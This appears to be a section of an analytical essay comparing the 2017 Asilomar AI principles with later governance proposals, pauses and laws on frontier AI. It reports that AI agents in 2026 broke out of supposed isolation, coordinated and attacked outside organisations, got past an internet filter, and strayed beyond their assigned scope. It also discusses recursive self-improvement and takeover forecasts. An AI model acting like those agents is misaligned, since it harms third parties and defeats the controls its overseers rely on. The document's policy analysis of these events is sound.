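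A small outside test was less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot refute a company-wide figure, but they suggest that AI may be taking over the engineering faster than the judgement that research requires.

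Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". If he is right, the Asilomar principle already applies on the broad reading. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would fit the principle's phrase "designed to" much more closely than a coding assistant does.

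### The pauses of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

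Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India covered OpenAI's September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The table mentions reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

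| Company | What had happened | What the company stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for models headed for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Its models breached three organisations | External cybersecurity tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
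| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot | The affected run, and all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it is confident that it has additional safeguards |

The Associated Press gave a different cause for the September pause, tying it to incidents during the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

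These were real safety and control measures, and OpenAI's September pause was a severe one. It covers the company's internal work as well as training. Taken literally, it would also stop the most capable models from doing research, since a research agent can do little without tools. But the July attack showed that the earlier controls had not been strict in practice, because hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated had cooperated. OpenAI also decides for itself when its new safeguards are good enough. The biologists of 1975 published the safeguards for each level of risk before the work resumed, so outsiders could at least see what a laboratory had to do.

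The pauses also came after the incidents, whereas the Self-Improvement principle's use of "could" implies that controls should be in place beforehand. The shelved release was closer to precaution because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the public had the model. But a company can still use a model it withholds from the public to build the next one, and the danger of self-improvement comes from that internal use.

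The companies were responding to agents that broke into other people's systems or exceeded their instructions, and none of the reported triggers was the growing share of research that AI does. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and announced its research intern nine days later.

The reasons the companies gave do not include the Asilomar principles either. Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model that did not meet strengthened controls, after saying it could not rule out that the model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. That level comes from OpenAI's own frontier safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. The principles may have made such policies easier to propose inside companies.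 But a company whose software has broken into another company has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whether or not anyone there signed the principles in 2017.

A limit announced in advance would be better evidence that a company was following the Self-Improvement principle. Anthropic already estimates how much of its research Claude leads. It could promise, for example, to let outside inspectors check its controls before that share passes 40%, and to hold the share there if they found the controls too weak.

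## How the demands made after ChatGPT differ

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) cited one of the Asilomar principles in asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter appeared less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and now has 31,810 signatories. AI companies, however, did not cite the principles when they paused work in 2026.

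### From an agreed premise to a stop

The signatories quoted the Importance principle almost word for word. They wrote that "this level of planning and management is not happening" and that the labs were in an out-of-control race. They concluded that training should therefore pause.

The Importance principle asks for "commensurate" care, meaning care in proportion to the change AI could bring. When care falls short, people can either add more of it or slow AI down. If adding care takes time, slowing AI is the only remedy that works at once, and the signatories wanted to hold AI back while safety work and regulation caught up. The principle allows this but does not favour it, so the argument for a pause needs a further reason. Someone like Guruduth Banavar of IBM, who supported the principle because he expected AI to solve large problems in health and education, could have responded to the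 same shortfall by asking for more safety research and no pause.

The pause letter's argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that adequate planning was not happening, which the Asilomar attendees never voted on. Dan Weld complained in 2017 that the Capability Caution principle seemed to imply an urgency he did not share. The pause letter gave the Importance principle that kind of urgency.

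The 2017 drafters asked for care and effort to match the size of the change or danger. The 2023 signatories instead wanted developers to be confident that a system's risks would be manageable, and wanted this confidence to "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". A company can increase its effort by spending more money, but it has to learn more about the risks to justify greater confidence.

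"Pause Giant AI Experiments" demanded systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" and, in a footnote, cited the OECD's AI Principles as legal precedent. The Principles are a poor precedent because they are not legally binding and set a different kind of standard. They rule out "unreasonable" safety risk, which limits how much risk is acceptable, while "beyond a reasonable doubt" sets how sure people must be that a system is safe.

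Dario Amodei, who now wants to slow AI down, thinks the pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the question was always what people would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, so he compared studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Nate Soares had similarly complained that the Risks principle ignored tractability. Amodei's objection is a good one for alignment research, but the signatories also wanted new regulators, auditors and liability rules, and governments could have worked on those without better models.

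Two months after the pause letter, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement, which Brookings quotes, on the risk of extinction from AI. They wanted reducing that risk to be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Risks principle had called for mitigation "commensurate" with a risk's expected impact but gave no benchmark, and this comparison provides a rough one. The statement doesn't specify who should act or how, so a government could agree with it without changing its policies.

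### Four kinds of demand

The more specific texts that followed fall into four groups:

- **Threshold commitments** are promises by developers to add safeguards, or to stop, when a model reaches a stated level of risk or capability. The UK government published the best-known set, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, with 16 companies as signatories.
- **Legal duties** bind companies whether or not they agree. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.
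- **A conditional prohibition** is a ban that stays in place until stated conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for one.
- **Slowing by agreement** means that companies or governments jointly limit the pace of development. Employees of AI companies prepared the ground for this in a July 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier".

| Text | Harm | Evidence | Response | Force |
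|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Severe risks, which each company defines | A risk above the company's own threshold | Reduce the risk or, in the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model | 16 companies at first, voluntarily |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (2024) | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | More than 10^25 operations in training | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Companies that supply the EU market; fines |
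| *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) | Not named in the statement itself | No scientific consensus on safety, or no strong public support | Do not develop superintelligence | Nobody named; "we call for" |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (2026) | AI development that outruns understanding and control | A "real risk" | Build the means to slow down | A request to the US government |

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

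Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides in advance which risks would be intolerable, tests its models for them, and explains how it will keep them below that threshold. If no safeguard is enough, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". For example, a company could decide that a model able to guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus would be an intolerable risk. It would then test each new model for that ability and withhold any model that had it, unless its safeguards worked.

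This avoids one weakness of the Risks principle, because testing for a specific ability is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But each company sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and judges its own safeguards, whereas the biologists of 1975 agreed on one scale for everybody.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

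Anthropic's revised policy makes a pause depend on whether the company is ahead in the race, as well as on the danger. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead promised that OpenAI would stop competing if a suitable rival was close to building AGI first. Neither promise applies if the two companies are level. The revision is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which make no exception for companies without a lead.

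Nine months later Anthropic nonetheless postponed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. It may wait longer if its security and alignment work has not improved enough by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That makes the delay more precautionary than the company's August pause. But he presented the measures as experiments, so Anthropic can end them whenever it likes.

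### Duties in law

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and does not require anyone to estimate the probability of harm first. Officials presume that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, and the European Commission can add models below that line. The developer must notify the Commission and may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence.

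If the argument fails, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can demand that it withdraw a model. A company does not need permission before it trains or sells a model, so a model can be on sale while the company and the Commission are still discussing whether its safeguards are good enough.

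Amodei (2026) proposed something closer to a licence on 30 November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law for the companies that build the most capable models. They would have to assess risks when they start training a model or using it internally, as well as before they release it. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would check models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. According to Diario TI, regulators could then block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei left the thresholds to a qualified agency and suggested no values.

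He compared the compulsory rules he wants to those for aircraft and medicines, but a power to block differs from a licensing system when tests are inconclusive. A regulator with a power to block has to find an unacceptable risk before it can act, whereas a licensing system makes a company wait until it can show its model is safe.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported most of the proposals but doubted that they had "teeth", because companies could write risk reports that satisfied the law and revealed little. As evidence, thezvi noted that Anthropic had written one framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. Amodei also proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which might help. But thezvi reported that companies had not given evaluators full access, partly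 to protect their intellectual property.

US officials had already forced companies to suspend or delay some models without any law of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after finding similar capabilities in it. These were enforced precautions, based on what the models could do before anyone had proved harm. The legal basis for the Anthropic suspension, however, was trade rules.

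### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep control, and "strong public buy-in". The institute has counted more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter has.

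Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This definition is less demanding than one that requires AI to far exceed people at everything. A system that narrowly beat every expert at 60% of cognitive tasks and failed at the rest would qualify.

Signatories disagree about whether the statement they signed calls for a ban. One of them wrote in Asia Times that it was "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. Stuart Russell called it neither a ban nor "even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only required adequate safety measures. Russell's description is fair if scientists can learn to build superintelligence safely within a few years, but the statement amounts to a permanent ban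 if they never can.

The drafters left both conditions vague. If "broad" means 90%, the threshold the institute set at Asilomar, 11 sceptics out of 100 scientists can keep the ban in place, whereas if it means two-thirds, 34 are needed.

Public buy-in is hard to measure too. In the institute's own US poll, 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95% may include people who want modest regulation or have no opinion.

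Yoshua Bengio helped draft the Montreal Declaration and signed this statement. In 2018 he and his co-drafters asked developers to anticipate harmful consequences "as far as possible". In 2025 he said that scientists must find out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Hardly any technology meets that standard, and the statement asks only for consensus that development will be safe and controllable.

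### Slowing down together

The July 2026 petition is much milder. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatories from frontier AI companies. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that development could then accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

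The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed it, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to plan for one. Planning is a sensible response to weak evidence because it requires much less sacrifice than slowing down.

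The petition repeats a pattern from 2017, when the 90% rule favoured principles that were hard to oppose. Fortune called its language "slightly vague". In a clause-by-clause critique, Soares complained that "emerging risks" could mean either AI agents that break out of tests or machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and approved of it because it let people with different views of the danger sign.

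The petition has more institutional support than the 2017 list had, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. By one count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and Google DeepMind's had signed by 28 July. Anca Dragan, who supported the Importance principle in 2017 as a Berkeley academic, signed as Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

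In September, Amodei proposed three steps for pacing. First, companies would admit permanent outside evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

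His November essay added a waiting period. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next ones. An agency could extend the wait, and safety research with the new model could continue during it. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models. A waiting period is a specific limit, announced in advance, while the 2017 Asilomar Self-Improvement principle covers the same process but names no particular measure.

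Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on the rejected text for the EU guidelines, found the offer absurdly small. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50. Häggström, who thinks the driver needs to stop, raised that figure to 85 after the second essay (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

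Häggström assumed, optimistically in his view, that the dangerous level of capability lies six generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. On that assumption, Anthropic's wait would add at most 84 days in total, and less if the previous model continues the research during the wait. The waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540 days. He wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The legal waits would come close to that, but Anthropic's would fall far short.

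### What happens while experts disagree

The early and late texts differ most in what they require while experts disagree.

| Text | Open question | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Capability Caution (2017) | How capable can AI become? | People should not assume a limit, and development continues |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Is the risk below the threshold? | The company decides |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Does a very large model pose a systemic risk? | Officials presume that it does, and the company can still sell it |
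| *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) | Can people build superintelligence safely? | Nobody may build it |
| Amodei's legal proposal (2026) | Is a much more capable model safe to use in building its successor? | The company waits 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency says so |

Capability Caution (2017) and the 2025 statement both start from a lack of consensus but draw opposite practical conclusions from it. Suppose that 60 out of 100 experts think superintelligence can be made safe and 40 do not. Under Capability Caution, a laboratory can carry on as long as it does not assume that superintelligence is impossible. Under the 2025 statement, it may not build superintelligence until many of the 40 change their minds. The 2025 statement thus shifts the burden of proof from critics to the laboratory.

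This puts a heavier burden on the developer than the Wingspread participants did, because a company with a sound proof of safety would still have to wait for scientists in general to accept the proof.

The condition of public buy-in concerns consent more than evidence. Even if every scientist agreed that a system was safe, the ban would remain if people did not want the system, perhaps because they expected it to take their jobs. The Montreal Declaration similarly leaves it to citizens to determine the ends that give meaning to risks.

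The Asilomar list set one condition on superintelligence. Under principle 23, in the Future of Life Institute's wording, people should develop it only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for the benefit of all humanity. This restricts only the purpose of superintelligence, so a developer with good intentions could claim to comply without knowing how to control the system.

Soares defended the new default by comparing AI to a bridge. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a greater than 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, officials would close it immediately. The comparison shows why doubt should sometimes count against the builder. But nobody has authority over every AI laboratory in the world as officials do over a bridge, and while drivers can usually take another road, people disagree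 about whether safer kinds of AI could provide the same benefits.

### Do principles 19 to 21 require a ban?

Someone can consistently accept Capability Caution, the Importance principle and the Risks principle and still reject the ban. She can admit that superintelligence may be possible, plan for it carefully, and fund safety research in proportion to superintelligence's expected impact while companies keep building. The Risks principle calls for "planning and mitigation". In Turner and Hartzell's terms, mitigation reduces the harm while the activity continues, whereas a ban is abstinence.

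She would need at least five more premises to reach the ban:

1. Superintelligence is attainable, and soon enough to matter now.
2. The expected harm from building it is greater than the benefits that a ban would delay.
3. Safeguards cannot reduce the danger enough while development continues.
4. Governments can enforce a ban, so that it does not simply hand the technology to whoever ignores it.
5. When experts disagree about safety, the doubters should prevail.

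MIRI's *The Problem* argues for the first three. It claims that there is no ceiling on AI at the human level, pointing out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. The Go example shows that a machine can pass the human level quickly in one field, but not that it will do so in all of them. MIRI's claim is compatible with Capability Caution because it denies one particular limit and gives reasons.

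On safeguards, the MIRI researchers argue that developers shape a model's behaviour without knowing what goals they have given it. Developers usually improve a system by letting it fail and correcting it, but they might not be able to correct a superintelligence with the wrong goals after it fails. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively soon.

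The fifth premise, the rule about disagreement, is almost unnecessary if the chance of extinction is 90%, because few people would accept such odds for any benefit, but the case for a ban depends heavily on it if the chance is 1%. The signatories of the 2025 statement did not have to agree on a probability. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed, once suggested a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years. He and the MIRI researchers can support the same ban, but his case for it depends more on the rule about disagreement.

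### Later texts that ask for less

Not every later text is stronger than the 2017 principles. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, an internal team and an outside auditor each check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee oversees it all.

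The accord improves on the Asilomar list only in how firmly it commits its signers. Individuals signed the 2017 list, whereas the heads of six companies signed the accord and wrote that their companies were "committed to doing this". The accord also provides for outside auditors, whom the 2017 list mentions only for court decisions.

Otherwise the accord is less demanding. None of its four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. The Risks principle covers every AI risk and singles out existential ones, while the accord concentrates on a few dangers that companies already test for. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as corporate self-policing. The signatories wrote only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws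 or regulations".

The same day, Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition of the term. This could complicate efforts to ban superintelligence, because a ban would need its own definition if officials used the word for every chatbot.

The other example comes from Asilomar itself, where more than 100 experts met in April 2026 to discuss AI and weapons of mass destruction. The secretariat then adopted seven principles. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) includes one clause that is stricter than anything on the 2017 list. Under it, new military surveillance systems and nuclear command systems should enter service "only when they are shown to decrease the risk of nuclear weapons use". Showing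 that a system does not increase that risk would not be enough.

The principle for AI developers is much weaker. They should assess a model's emerging capabilities before releasing it and support stronger oversight as risks increase, but the principle does not require them to withhold a model that does badly in the assessment. Berke and colleagues were also concerned with a different harm, that of nuclear and biological weapons, whose danger to humanity "predate[s] the development of AI". They did not mention superintelligence. The difference in strength between the principles suggests that experts find it easier to shift the burden of proof for one dangerous use than for a technology with many uses.

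### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor offer an alternative to the stronger demands. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, doubt that superintelligence will suddenly escape control, and distrust estimates of the probability of extinction. Instead, they recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks, including ones nobody predicted.

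Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nonproliferation, or keeping powerful models in a few hands. If only three companies may hold such models, a theft from one could do great damage, and few people elsewhere would have experience defending against them. They also argue that many defences belong outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email can't detect whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email filter may catch the fraud.

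The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives their view some support. The damage was small, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Amodei replied that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet by controlling huge numbers of infected computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast does not settle the dispute either. The disaster would be terrible, but the world could recover from it, so the forecast is also a reason to invest in better defences.

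Resilience is an inadequate answer only to harms that people cannot recover from. The MIRI researchers think superintelligence would cause such harm, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that is unlikely. For lesser harms, slowing down and resilience support each other, because slowing down gives companies and governments time to repair software and train inspectors. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the option to gain time for that kind of work.

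A July 2025 commentary published by Brookings raised a different objection, that governments with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first. This rested partly on the claim that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at a technician's level. By September 2026, OpenAI claimed, by its own measurements, to have an automated research intern. The argument about limited resources still has force, but the commentary also accepted that protective measures would become necessary as general intelligence approached.

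### The price of waiting

Delaying AI also leads to deaths if AI would have prevented them. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and that AI might cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the case for a ban depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent one death in ten, so that a ten-year ban would lead to 60 million deaths that could have been prevented. Suppose also that careful development without a ban would halve the risk of extinction, while ten more years of research would cut it by nine-tenths.

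| Risk of extinction without precautions | Expected deaths with careful development | Expected deaths with a ten-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 million | 68 million |
| 10% | 400 million | 140 million |

The two options are equal at a risk of about 1.9%. Below that, the ban causes more deaths than it prevents, at least if future generations are left out. The Risks principle therefore cannot settle the question without a probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can supply. Other assumptions would change the break-even point a lot.

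Supporters of the 2025 statement reply that people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. According to Hardin, they want controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. If such tools prevented five of every six deaths that superintelligence would, the ten-year ban in the example would lead to 10 million deaths, and the break-even risk would fall to about 0.3%. Nobody knows how much narrower tools can do, but researchers can start to find out without building superintelligence.

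### If others carry on

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that leading AI developers increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. The table shows one company's payoff, using invented numbers.

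| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| The company races | 4 | 1 |

Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. Repeating the game can change this if each company can see what the other is doing. Over three rounds, two companies that keep slowing down get 9 each, while a company that races secretly throughout gets 12. If its rival discovers this after the first round and starts racing too, the first company gets 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. A company gains by cheating only if the cheating stays hidden, so Amodei's outside evaluators matter more to an agreement than any promise about speed.

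Governments are harder to inspect than companies, and some do not want an agreement. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's call with "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep American dominance. That suspicion has some basis. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants tighter restrictions on the chips China can buy. If chip controls preserve the American lead, the United States can slow down without falling behind, but China has less reason to join in.

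Competition is also one of three reasons Amodei gives for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", along with AI's great benefits and his belief that people can build it safely. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to weaken the argument from competition, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would not, a treaty with China would not change his mind, and the dispute would again be about whether companies can show they know how to build AI safely.
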